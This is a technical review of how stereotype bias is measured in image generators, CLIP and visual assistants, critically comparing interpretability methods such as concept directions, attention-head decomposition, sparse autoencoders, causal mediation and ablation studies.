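Maurya and colleagues say that generators "encode and amplify" stereotypes about income and skin tone, but their experiment can't show amplification. Darker-skinned people earn less on average in many societies, and the study has no figures on the real difference in skin tone between rich and poor families. The generators could be exaggerating that difference, matching it or understating it.

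None of these audits compares the images with the generator's own training data, so they can't show whether a model adds to the imbalances it learned. Girrbach and colleagues found that training data predicts much of the variation in Stable Diffusion's gender associations, but that doesn't answer the question either, because the finding is about differences between words and not the total amount of bias.

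### Newer versions

Gupta and Brown's comparison is the most direct test of whether newer generators are less biased, because it uses the same prompts and the same classifier for four versions of Stable Diffusion. The share of men was 77% in both versions 1.5 and 2.1, rose to 81% in SDXL and fell to 70% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The latest version improved mainly on jobs that women dominate, but it drew 98% of pilots as men, up from 80–88% in the earlier versions. Its share of White people, 62%, was also the highest of the four.

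They also ran a small test of OpenAI's GPT Image 1 on five jobs, with 20 images per job. About 70% of the people in its images were men, compared with 84% for the Stable Diffusion models on the same jobs. The samples are too small to show much about any one job, and the test used only one prompt wording for GPT Image 1, compared with five for the Stable Diffusion models.

Several of these models already have successors. Stability AI followed Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL with versions 3 and 3.5, and OpenAI followed DALL·E 3 with GPT Image 1 and then 1.5. But old versions of open models can stay in use for years because anyone can keep running a downloaded copy. Gupta and Brown describe SDXL, the most male-skewed of the four models they audited, as one of the most widely adopted. Commercial generators can change even if the user doesn't choose a new version. Balestri tested the versions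 available on January 28, 2026, so those results may not describe what the same services produce now.

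## How are concepts extracted from inside a model?

Auditing a model's internals requires finding which activations represent "male", "doctor" or any other concept. These activations are unlabeled and numerous. In ViT-L-14, a common CLIP image encoder, each of the 24 layers produces 257 vectors per image, one for each of 256 patches and one that gathers information for the final embedding.

Researchers use four main methods to find concepts among these numbers: concept directions, splitting an embedding among attention heads, sparse autoencoders and causal mediation.

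### Concept directions

A concept direction is a vector that points from activations without a concept toward activations with it. To find one for "woman", an auditor runs photos of women and a set of random photos through the model, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The concept direction, also called a concept activation vector, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.

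*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) uses these vectors in a test called TCAV, which measures whether a concept affects a classifier's decisions. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains it with a model's score for "doctorness" and the concept "woman". For each photo x, the test calculates how the doctor score would change if the activations moved a tiny step in the "woman" direction:

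S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

Here a(x) is the photo's activation vector, h is the rest of the network, which turns that vector into a doctor score, and v is the concept direction. The gradient ∇h lists how strongly the score responds to each number in the vector. The TCAV score is the share of doctor photos for which S is positive. If S is positive for 20 of 100 photos and negative for the rest, the TCAV score is 0.20, and moving the activation vector a small step toward "woman" would lower the doctor score for the other 80.

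The method needs example photos for each concept and access to the model's gradients. It returns one direction per concept and layer, and one score for each class. The auditor can choose the concepts after the model is trained, but the test covers only those concepts. Each direction also captures anything else the example photos have in common. If most of the photos of women were taken indoors, the direction for "woman" will partly represent indoor settings.

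CLIP allows a shortcut, because its text encoder can supply the direction without any photos. Yasser and colleagues describe each concept with five short texts, such as "Man", "Masculine face" and "He" for male. They embed the texts, scale each vector to length 1 and average them. They then compare these directions with the average output of each attention head for photos of one occupation:

demographic similarity = cos(head's average output for nurses, "female" direction)

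occupation similarity = cos(head's average output for nurses, "nurse" direction)

An attention head is flagged if its output is clearly closer to one demographic direction than to the others and is also somewhat similar to the occupation. This produces a list of heads instead of a single score for a whole layer.

This version assumes that a direction taken from text means the same thing when applied to image vectors, which is doubtful. Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues point out in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) that CLIP-style models arrange images and texts differently within the shared space, so the two kinds of vector aren't interchangeable.

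### Splitting an embedding among attention heads

In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, so the final embedding is a sum of contributions that an auditor can separate. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, write the sum for CLIP's image encoder roughly like this:

embedding = starting vector + Σ (contribution of each attention head) + Σ (contribution of each MLP)

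An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each position separately. Every term in the sum that makes up the image embedding is a vector in the space that CLIP's images and texts share, so an auditor can compare it with a phrase. The dot product of the image embedding with the text embedding of "a photo of a doctor" is the sum of each term's dot product with that text embedding. This shows how much each head raises or lowers the photo's match with "doctor". Each head's contribution is also a sum over the patches of the picture, so the auditor can see which parts of the photo the effect comes from.

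Most of the terms have little effect on accuracy. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the contributions of all the MLPs in a ViT-L-14 model with their averages over many images, its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photos, fell only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Doing the same to all the attention layers except the last four also made little difference, which left 64 attention heads to explain.

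To describe what a head does, they developed an algorithm called TextSpan. It needs a collection of unlabeled images and a list of candidate descriptions, in their case about 3,500 sentences that ChatGPT wrote. It works as follows:

1. Record the head's contribution c for every image, and embed every description as a vector r.
2. For each description, calculate r · c for all the images, and pick the description whose values vary most from image to image.
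3. Remove that direction from all the contributions, using c − (c · r / ‖r‖²) r, and from the other descriptions in the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is long enough.

Step 3 prevents the algorithm from choosing a near-copy of a description it already has. The algorithm produces a ranked list of descriptions for each head. One list begins with "Photo captured in the Arizona desert" and continues with other places, another is about colors, and a third is about the number of objects. With 60 descriptions per head, and with averages replacing everything outside the last four attention layers, the model still reached 72.77% accuracy on ImageNet. The descriptions therefore cover most of what the heads contribute to this task.

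TextSpan can only select descriptions from the list it is given, so it will miss a head's role if nothing on the list describes it. Yasser and colleagues added 42 occupations and six gender and age groups to the original list so that TextSpan could select demographic descriptions as well as general ones. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that some heads have no clear role. The sum also shows only direct contributions. If an early head detects a person's gender and a later head uses that information, the sum attributes the effect entirely to the later head.

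TextSpan probably works better on larger models. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) applied it to several versions of CLIP and had ChatGPT name the common theme in each attention head's list of descriptions, after showing it five hand-labeled examples. The study then scored how entangled the heads' roles were. The two large models scored 0.34 and 0.36, while the four smaller ones scored between 0.44 and 0.54.

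### Sparse autoencoders

An attention head is a unit that the model's designers chose, and a single head can handle many concepts. A single neuron may also respond to several, such as cellphones and rulers. A common explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts must overlap. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate them by learning a new, much larger set of units, called features.

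Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, give the standard formulas. An encoder turns the activation vector v into feature values f, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

f = σ(W_enc (v − b))

v̂ = W_dec f + b

W_enc and W_dec are tables of learned weights, b is a learned offset, and σ sets negative values to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the rebuilt vector. Training minimizes:

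loss = ‖v − v̂‖² + λ Σ |f|

The first part penalizes errors in the rebuilt vector, the second penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Many newer versions drop the second part and keep only the K largest feature values.

Training an autoencoder requires many images but no labels. Pach and colleagues used ImageNet photos and gave their largest autoencoders 64 times as many features as the CLIP layer has dimensions. One of their autoencoders reproduced 31.3% of the variation in the vectors with K = 1, 66.8% with K = 20, and 74.9% with K = 50, though the features were less specific at K = 50. Some information about gender could be in the variation that the features fail to reproduce, and switching off a "male" feature would not remove it.

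The features come without names, so an auditor usually labels each one by looking at the images that activate it most strongly, or by having another model describe those images. Automatic labels can introduce stereotypes. For example, CLIP-Dissect, a popular tool, uses a CLIP-style model to choose the best word for each feature from a list. If that model links nurses with women, the tool could give the label "nurse" to a feature that responds to women.

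Another approach avoids the naming problem by starting with words. SpLiCE, an earlier method that Peirone and colleagues describe, takes a fixed vocabulary and searches for a few words whose text embeddings add up to the image embedding z:

minimize ‖z − Σ wᵢcᵢ‖² + Σ |wᵢ|

Here cᵢ is the embedding of word i and wᵢ is its weight. Because text and image vectors don't match exactly, Peirone and colleagues drop the requirement to rebuild each embedding precisely. Their method, GRACE, is designed mainly to keep similar images similar after the conversion to words. Both methods give features clear names, but neither can reveal a concept that is missing from the vocabulary.

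### A worked example

Suppose a sparse autoencoder rebuilds the embedding of a photo exactly from three features:

v = 0.9 × doctor + 0.4 × male + 0.2 × white coat

Each feature direction has length 1. "Doctor" is at right angles to the other two, but "white coat" and "male" have a cosine of 0.5, perhaps because most people in white coats in the training photos were men. The photo's similarity to "male" is then:

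v · male = 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50

‖v‖² = 0.9² + 0.4² + 0.2² + 2 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.09

cos(v, male) = 0.50 / √1.09 = 0.48

Switching off the "male" feature leaves 0.9 × doctor + 0.2 × white coat. The dot product with "male" falls to 0.10 and the squared length to 0.85, so the cosine is 0.10 / √0.85 = 0.11. The cosine stays above zero because the "white coat" feature points partly toward "male". A search using the edited embedding would still slightly favor the photo for male terms.

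The table compares this edit with two others. Projection subtracts everything that lies along the "male" direction, whichever feature it came from.

| Edit | Cosine with "male" | Cosine with "white coat" | Cosine with "doctor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| Switch off "male" | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| Switch off "white coat" | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| Project out "male" | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.98 |

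Projection completely removes the similarity to "male", but it also removes part of the representation of the white coat, which is in the photo. Switching off the "male" feature preserves the coat but leaves some of the association. The better edit depends on whether the link between coats and men is part of the stereotype to be removed.

Every edit in the table also changes the similarity to "doctor", although none of them changes the "doctor" feature. The edits make the vector shorter, so "doctor" accounts for more of what remains. Even switching off "white coat" lowers the similarity to "male", from 0.48 to 0.41. A change in a score after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited feature was responsible, unless the auditor knows how much other edits would change the same score.

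A concept direction would have given only the similarity of 0.48 for this photo, without showing that a fifth of the dot product comes from the coat.

### Causal mediation

Causal mediation tests how much of the difference between two outputs passes through one component. It starts from counterfactual pairs like those used to audit visual assistants, such as two photos of the same hospital scene, one with a woman in scrubs and the other with a man. The auditor runs the model on both photos and saves the activations, then reruns the woman's photo with one component's activation replaced by its value from the man's photo.

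Let y be the output of interest, such as the similarity to "doctor" minus the similarity to "nurse", and let z be the component's activation. Then:

total effect = y(man's photo) − y(woman's photo)

indirect effect = y(woman's photo, with z from the man's photo) − y(woman's photo)

direct effect = y(man's photo, with z from the woman's photo) − y(woman's photo)

The indirect effect is the part of the total effect that passes through the component, and the direct effect is the part that takes other routes. Suppose y is −0.010 for the woman and 0.020 for the man, a total effect of 0.030. If replacing one head's activation for the woman with its activation for the man raises her y to 0.005, the indirect effect is 0.015, half of the total.

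Repeating the swap for every component across many pairs ranks the components by their share of the effect. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues used this method in 2020 to find attention heads that carry gender bias in the language model GPT-2, as Yasser and colleagues note. Unlike the sum behind TextSpan, a swap also captures a component's indirect effects, because later layers respond to the changed activation.

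The method takes a lot of compute, because testing each of ViT-L-14's 384 attention heads separately requires 384 extra runs per pair of photos. The shares also don't have to add up to 100%, because components interact. If two heads carry the same information and either is enough, swapping only one may change nothing, so both will look unimportant. Other differences between the two photos, such as a stethoscope in only one of them, can also distort the result, as in any counterfactual test.

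### Testing whether the model uses a concept

Finding a concept inside a model doesn't prove that the model uses it for a particular task. A linear classifier might be able to read a person's gender from a layer even if the rest of the network doesn't use that information when it scores occupations. Text descriptions have the same limitation. When TextSpan describes a head with "a photo of a woman", the description shows how the head's output varies between images, but that variation may have no effect on whether a photo gets the label "nurse".

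Ablation tests a component's role by removing its contribution and measuring how the output changes. Setting the contribution to zero can give later layers an input unlike anything they received in training, so researchers often use mean ablation, which replaces the contribution with its average over many images. The component then contributes the same value for every photo, so it can no longer help the model distinguish men from women.

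The result needs a comparison, because removing almost anything can change a score. Gandelsman and colleagues show how large this effect can be with Waterbirds, a test set of bird photos pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Models tend to rely on the background, so they misclassify water birds in forests more often. The researchers used TextSpan's descriptions to find heads that respond to locations, then ablated those heads. As a control, they ablated 10 random heads in each of five trials and reported the best result. The table gives worst-group accuracy, the accuracy for the combination of bird and background that the model handles worst.

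| Model | Location heads ablated | Best of five random sets ablated | No ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-14 | 72.9% | 57.7% | 47.7% |
| ViT-B-16 | 57.5% | 52.3% | 45.6% |
| ViT-H-14 | 43.3% | 37.0% | 37.2% |

In ViT-L-14, the best random set of heads achieved 10 points of the 25-point improvement, which leaves 15 as evidence for the selected heads' role. Without this control, the whole improvement would seem to come from removing location information. In ViT-B-16, random heads could achieve more than half of the improvement.

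The choice of control affects how convincing such a result is. Random heads from early layers are a weak control because their direct contributions hardly affect the output. Yasser and colleagues therefore draw the same number of random heads from the same layers as the suspected heads, and repeat this 10 times. More repeats would be better, because even if the suspected heads were no different from the others, they would beat all 10 random sets about one time in 11.

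The control heads should also go through the same selection process as the suspected heads. Yasser and colleagues tried 2,400 combinations of cut-offs for choosing heads and kept the one that lowered their bias score most without reducing accuracy. They acknowledge that this is partly circular, because they later use the same score as the test, but note that the cut-offs only filter a ranking made without the score. Still, their random sets didn't go through a similar search. Choosing the heads on one set of photos and testing them on another would remove the problem.

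Even a well-controlled ablation removes everything a head contributes, so an effect on the labels for doctors might come from losing information about clothes rather than gender. If the ablation has no effect, the model may still use the concept, because other heads can carry the same information.

### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features twice?

If sparse autoencoders revealed the concepts a model uses, two trained on the same data should find the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on language models. They trained autoencoders on the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They then paired features across autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the encoder vectors and between the decoder vectors.

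Only 42% of the features were shared between autoencoders for Pythia 160M, a small model, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, a larger model whose autoencoders had four times as many features. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features appeared in only one. Many of these had clear meanings, so any single autoencoder probably misses some concepts that another would find. They conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but not a complete list of the concepts it uses.

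An autoencoder can have a low reconstruction error without having learned the features it would learn from more data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of text with versions trained on 500 million tokens (words or parts of words). With 5 million tokens, the rebuilt activations preserved nearly as much of the language model's behavior as they did with 500 million. But for one model, Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features closely matched those of the full version. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

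Some of the disagreement between runs may be harmless. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in the same two-dimensional plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly each time, but a feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of cases. Different runs seem to describe the same plane with different axes. If gender information is spread over such a plane, an auditor should remove the whole plane instead of a single feature.

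Common concepts also seem to be more stable than rare ones. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that small autoencoders find the most common concepts in the data, and larger ones find those plus rarer ones. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the features in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features had a match in all five larger sizes. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of text still shared 26–59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard statistical method.

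These results conflict less than they seem to, because Paulo and Belrose also found that smaller autoencoders shared more of their features, and that the features found in only one autoencoder included the most rarely active ones. If the same holds for images, a feature for perceived gender should be fairly stable, because gender cues appear in most photos of people. A feature for a narrow combination, such as women in surgical masks, would be less reliable. But the experiments by Paulo and Belrose, Ghosh and colleagues, and Peng and colleagues all used text, so an auditor who finds a "gender" feature in CLIP should train a second autoencoder and check that a similar feature appears and that ablating it has a similar effect.

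### Are the features useful?

A concept that someone can label is often easier to detect without a sparse autoencoder. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks for text, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. They trained classifiers on sparse autoencoder features and compared them with five standard methods that used a language model's activations directly.

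The researchers expected the features to help most when examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabeled, or when the test data differed from the training data. On average, the features did worse than logistic regression, a simple linear method, in all four situations. With plenty of good data, the feature-based classifier scored best in validation on only 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding it to the available methods slightly lowered the average test score.

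An audit of a known concept such as perceived gender should therefore start with a linear classifier. The main reason to use a sparse autoencoder is to discover concepts nobody had thought to label, and these tests don't measure how well it does that. Practical usefulness has also become a higher priority at Anthropic, whose interpretability team long aimed to explain neural networks fully but now focuses more on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

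The evidence from CLIP itself is more encouraging. Pach and colleagues measured how specific each feature is by averaging the similarity between the images that activate it, giving more weight to images that activate it strongly. A feature that responds only to koalas scores about 0.9. The highest-scoring original neuron in each CLIP layer they tested scored 0.01, while the best features in the largest autoencoders scored 1.00. This comparison favors the autoencoders, which had up to 64 times as many features as the layer had neurons. But even with equal numbers, about 90% of the features were more specific than the original neurons.

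People mostly agreed with the score. In 1,000 questions, participants saw the top images for two features and chose the set that seemed more focused on one thing. The majority chose the higher-scoring feature 79% of the time, and 93.5% of the time when the scores were furthest apart. But a high score does not show that a feature matters to the model. A feature that responds only to a few nearly identical photos would also score well.

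Pach and colleagues also changed features inside CLIP's image encoder to see whether this affected LLaVA, a visual assistant that uses the encoder. Raising a "pencil" feature changed LLaVA's output from a love poem to a text about pencils. In a larger test, they raised 1,000 features one at a time and asked LLaVA to describe a blank white image in one word. They then scored how well each word fitted the images that most strongly activated the feature, on a scale where a random label scores 0.185 and a correct one 0.283. Raising the features increased the average score from 0.212 to 0.259.

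This shows that the features can influence LLaVA's output, but the changes were artificial. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (Lanza, Lee and Wermter, 2026) later followed the same approach and set features to nearly 20 times their average value. A feature that changes the output at that strength may have little effect at its normal level. Ablation is better suited to showing what the model does with ordinary photos.

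Features that are easy to understand are only slightly more likely to be good at steering a model. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, scored all 65,536 features of a CLIP autoencoder on both qualities:

| | Weak at steering | Good at steering |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to interpret | 36.3% | 25.0% |
| Easy to interpret | 19.9% | 18.8% |

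Of the features with above-average interpretability scores, 49% were also above average at steering, compared with 41% of the others. An auditor who picks the feature with the clearest "gender" label therefore still knows little about whether changing it will have any effect.

The autoencoder also lacked features for many concepts. It had features for 96% of the concepts in a list of 1,197 basic visual concepts, but for only 55% and 73% of those in two longer lists related to ImageNet, the dataset it was trained on. If an auditor finds no feature for a stereotype, the autoencoder may have missed it even though the model encodes it. Kulkarni and colleagues address this by deleting the least useful features and training new ones for concepts that the user names, but the user must again know what to look for.

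### Concepts shared by images and text

A stereotype in a visual assistant may link something in the picture to a word in the answer, so features that respond to both images and text are of particular interest. Lanza and colleagues looked for such features in LLaVA-NeXT. They examined the first 5,000 of an autoencoder's 131,072 features and had a larger assistant describe the images and texts that activated each one. They classified 2,291 features as textual, 470 as visual and 132 as shared.

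The number of shared features depends heavily on how similar the two descriptions have to be. A slightly looser threshold gives 223, and a stricter one gives 23. The similarity scores come from CLIP and a similar model, ALIGN. This is a problem for audits of stereotypes because, if both models place "nurse" close to "woman", a feature that responds to pictures of women and to the word "nurse" could be counted as a single shared concept, when it is the kind of association the auditor wants to find.

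Visual features also remain less specific than textual ones. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) trained autoencoders on image patches and words in the assistant Qwen2.5-VL. Features in one middle layer averaged 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text on Pach and colleagues' specificity score. One feature for a park bench, for example, also responded to the grass around it.

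To reduce such mixing, Liao and colleagues group neighboring patches that the model treats as related and train the autoencoder to use the same features within a group and different features across groups. In the same layer, the overlap between a feature's active patches and the matching object rose from 0.516 to 0.594, where 1 is a perfect match. The features still pick up a lot of background. A feature that seems to stand for "woman" could partly respond to a kitchen behind her, and switching it off would then also remove some information about the kitchen.

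## Does looking inside locate stereotypes better than testing outputs?

Output tests can miss a stereotype that nobody thought to test for. Internal analysis can instead start by checking what each part of the model responds to. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) did this for OpenAI's CLIP in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. They looked at the images that activated individual neurons and found many neurons that respond to one idea in several forms. For example, a "finance" neuron responds to both piggy banks and a string of dollar signs.

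Some neurons link ideas in stereotyped ways. OpenAI's post *multimodal neurons* describes a "Middle East" neuron linked to terrorism, an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America, and a neuron that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. The Decoder's *openai discovers ai neuron previously known only from humans* adds an "entrepreneur" neuron that responds to California.

Output tests can find the same associations, but only if someone includes the right words. Agarwal and colleagues added "gorilla" and similar words to the list of labels and found that CLIP gave non-human labels most often to Black faces. Hamidieh and colleagues measured the link between Middle Eastern faces and "terrorist" in OpenCLIP three years after Goh and colleagues saw a similar link in a neuron.

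Finding a neuron that responds to two ideas doesn't show how much that association affects the model's outputs. Neurons can change labels, as Goh and colleagues showed when they made CLIP classify a photo of a dog as a piggy bank by adding dollar signs to it. But to know how the "Middle East" neuron affects a search for "terrorist", an auditor would have to remove its contribution and run the search again. Reading neurons one at a time also misses anything the model spreads over many of them. CLIP, for instance, represents most of the people it recognizes with combinations of neurons, not a separate neuron for each person.

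### Searching for the heads behind a known stereotype

Yasser and colleagues started instead from stereotypes in CLIP's outputs and looked for the attention heads responsible. Their model, a ViT-L-14 trained on two billion image-text pairs from LAION, has 384 heads. It classified 25,416 FACET photos into 42 occupations with 64.3% accuracy. Its labels differed significantly between men and women in 19 occupations, and by age in only seven.

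The researchers compared each head's output with text embeddings for gender and for occupations, and selected four heads in the last three layers. They then applied mean ablation to these heads and, as a control, to ten random sets of four heads from the same layers.

| Heads ablated | Accuracy | Overall gender bias (Cramér's V) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.30% | 0.381 |
| Four selected heads | 64.72% | 0.362 |
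| Four random heads, average of ten sets | 64.16% | 0.381 |

The overall reduction is only 5%, but it is much larger for some occupations. For doctors, V fell from 0.399 to 0.212, and most of the change came from a single head in the final layer, L23H4:

| Heads ablated | Female doctors labeled "doctor" | Female doctors labeled "nurse" | Male doctors labeled "doctor" | Male doctors labeled "nurse" |
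|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 78.2% | 37.2% | 39.4% |
| L23H4 | 26.3% | 60.9% | 38.3% | 37.8% |
| All four | 29.6% | 55.3% | 38.3% | 36.7% |

The photos include 179 female doctors. With all four heads ablated, about 41 fewer were labeled "nurse" and about 29 more were labeled "doctor"; the difference went to other wrong occupations. More than half of the female doctors were still labeled "nurse".

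Yasser and colleagues credit L23H4 with 87% of the reduction for doctors, because ablating it alone lowers V by 0.162 and ablating all four heads lowers V by 0.187. But the separate effects of the four heads add up to 0.246, more than their combined effect, so their effects partly overlap and the 87% isn't a share in the usual sense. One of the four, L22H14, had almost no effect for doctors.

Of the 19 occupations with a significant gender gap, 11 improved after ablation, seven got worse and one stayed the same. Accuracy rose by 7.6 points for doctors and 5.7 for soldiers but fell by 5.4 for nurses. Among craftsmen, about 15 more women and 17 fewer men received the right label. Because ablation can shift errors from one group to another, Yasser and colleagues present it as a way to diagnose bias rather than correct it.

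The overall score is also hard to interpret. Yasser and colleagues describe it as the average V over the occupations with significant gaps. But only nurses and doctors score above 0.381, and the values reported for the five most biased occupations mean the average can't exceed 0.28. The figure may instead come from a single table that pools all the photos. If so, even correct labels would count as bias wherever men and women in the photos hold different jobs. The results for doctors and craftsmen don't have this problem.

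### What the random heads rule out

The comparison with random heads is biased toward the selected heads, because they came from the best of 2,400 combinations of cut-offs on the same photos. But luck in that search is unlikely to explain the whole result. The scores of the ten random sets had a standard deviation of 0.002. If random sets followed a bell curve with that spread, the best of 2,400 would lower V by only about 0.007, whereas the selected heads lowered it by 0.019.

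But a bell curve fits poorly if one head matters far more than the others. The final layer has 16 heads, and each random set included one of them, so each set had a 1 in 16 chance of containing L23H4 and there is about an even chance that none of the ten did. Among 2,400 random sets, about 150 would contain it, and a search that kept the best set would probably pick one of those. A random search might therefore have found the same head without comparing any head to the word "woman".

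The experiment is thus fairly good evidence that L23H4 affects how this model labels doctors and nurses, but weaker evidence that text descriptions are a good way to find such heads. TextSpan offers some separate support, because its phrases for L23H4 include "A photo of a woman". A more direct check would be to ablate each of the 16 heads in the final layer separately, using photos that were not used in the selection.

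### No success for age

The same method failed for age. It selected three heads, and ablating them changed the overall age score only from 0.224 to 0.222. The clearest age gap was for guards. The model correctly labeled 89.3% of the young guards and 44.8% of the older ones. After the ablation, it still correctly labeled 44.8% of the older guards, and V had risen slightly, from 0.238 to 0.247. The test included only 29 older guards, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

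L23H4 was also one of the three "age" heads. Ablating the three lowered the gender score by 0.015, several times as much as it lowered the age score. A head labelled "age" can therefore have a different main function. Yasser and colleagues suggest that the model spreads age information over many heads, but accept that their way of ranking heads may work badly for age.

Because the method measures only direct contributions, L23H4 may also be passing on gender information from an earlier head.

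### Layer by layer in visual assistants

*Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* used causal mediation to look for the layers that matter in eight visual assistants. The researchers asked each assistant whether a photo contained, for example, a male doctor. They then changed "male" to "female" and measured how much the score for "yes" changed relative to the score for "no". Next, they repeated the second question while moving one layer's activations 40% of the way back to their values for the first question. They counted the part of the score change that this affected as the layer's contribution. Each assistant answered questions about 500 photos from FACET and 500 from MS-COCO.

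These are *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*'s results on FACET for four of the assistants:

| Assistant | Contribution of the last language layer | Contribution of the image layers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 65% | 34–35% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 111% | 78–79% |
| InstructBLIP, 7B | 50% | about 0% |
| InstructBLIP, 13B | 37% | about 0% |

A contribution can exceed 100% when a layer's effect and the effect of everything else have opposite signs.

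The study concludes that the language layers are the most sensitive, but its design makes this result likely. The photo never changed, and the gender cue was a word in the question. A cue in the text will mostly affect the layers that process text. The experiment tests how an assistant handles the words "male" and "female", not whether it treats a man and a woman in a photo differently.

The results for the image layers are harder to explain. LLaVA's image encoder receives the photo but not the question, so its activations should be identical for "male" and "female", and swapping them should change nothing. The image layers' contribution of about a third in the smaller LLaVA is probably an artifact of the procedure. One of the study's checks, on the first and last image layers, gives zero.

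InstructBLIP's shift toward the image layers when the question names no occupation could be another artifact, because its image encoder doesn't receive the question either. The researchers take the shift as evidence that such a map describes a model's response to one type of question rather than a fixed property of the model.

The researchers also estimated a layer's effect in normal use, from its ordinary activations and without exchanging anything, and the result was close to zero. A layer is sensitive if changing it would affect the answer, but the stereotype doesn't necessarily come from that layer.

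### Does a sensitive layer make a good target?

If sensitivity located stereotypes, weakening the most sensitive layers should change the bias most. The study tested this on six layers of the smaller LLaVA-1.5, with 1,000 FACET photos. The researchers scaled down some of the weights in one layer at a time and measured the change in a bias score that started at 0.326. These are the results with the weights at 70% of their original size:

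| Layer | Sensitivity | Change in bias score |
|---|---|---|
| First language layer | 0.038 | +0.043 |
| Middle language layer | 0.069 | +0.003 |
| Last language layer | 0.076 | +0.182 |
| First image layer | 0.039 | +0.183 |
| Middle image layer | 0.040 | +0.160 |
| Last image layer | 0.040 | +0.161 |

The second most sensitive layer had almost no effect, while the much less sensitive image layers had large ones. The study reports a correlation of 0.33 between sensitivity and effect, but the published values give about −0.18 when sensitivity means the size of a layer's effect, as in the table. With only six layers, neither estimate is precise. A measured correlation of 0.33 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.9.

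A more basic problem is that a better bias score could easily be a sign of damage. The score is the average probability of "yes" when the question names the wrong gender, for example when it asks about a female doctor but the photo shows a male one. The study counts a rise as less bias, but a rise means that the assistant agrees more often with a false description. The researchers say they can't separate debiasing from damage because they didn't test whether the weakened model could still do other tasks.

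The score changed by +0.161 when the researchers weakened the last image layer, no matter how much they weakened it. They suspect that the change in weights never took effect there. If so, the score should have stayed at 0.326, and something other than the weakening may also explain some of the change in the other rows.

The experiment is therefore too weak to show that sensitivity is useless for choosing targets, but the usefulness of these maps remains unproven. A developer who wants to use one to change a model would first have to test how the change affects the model's outputs.

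### Does the bias come from the image or the language?

An earlier study reached the opposite conclusion about where bias arises. Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Images Speak Louder than Words*, studied GLIP, a model that receives a photo and a list of object names and marks the objects it finds. They measured how often it reported objects that weren't there:

bias = Σ |false positive rate for photos of men − false positive rate for photos of women|

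The sum runs over all the objects. GLIP tended to falsely detect furniture and pets in photos of women, and vehicles in photos of men.

Because the formula uses absolute differences, chance alone produces a positive score. Weng and colleagues measured this chance score by splitting photos of one gender into two random halves and comparing the halves. They then removed gender cues by either masking the people in the photos or replacing "man" and "woman" in the text with "person".

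| | MS-COCO | PASCAL-SENTENCE |
|---|---|---|
| Men compared with women | 1.434 | 0.763 |
| Random halves, one gender | 0.278–0.359 | 0.341–0.381 |
| People masked in the photos | 0.967 | 0.664 |
| Gender words replaced in the text | 1.212 | 0.720 |

Masking the people in photos reduced the bias by 33% on MS-COCO and 13% on PASCAL-SENTENCE, about twice as much as changing the text did. Weng and colleagues conclude that image features contribute most to the bias. Removing gender information from the image encoder's attention heads alone had about 53% of the effect of masking.

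The MS-COCO result is well above chance, but on PASCAL-SENTENCE, chance could account for about half of the original score. A drop of 0.043 from changing the text is small by comparison. Masking a person also removes clothes, posture and anything the person is holding, so the drop from masking isn't purely an effect of gender. A mask of the same size elsewhere in the photo would have been a useful control.

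The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. GLIP's text input was a list of objects, so the text could have little effect, as Weng and colleagues acknowledge. The assistants were shown the same photos throughout, so the image could not account for any differences in their answers. Each study found the largest effect in the input, image or text, that had the strongest gender cue. Neither study shows which input generally matters more in models that read a full question about a photo.

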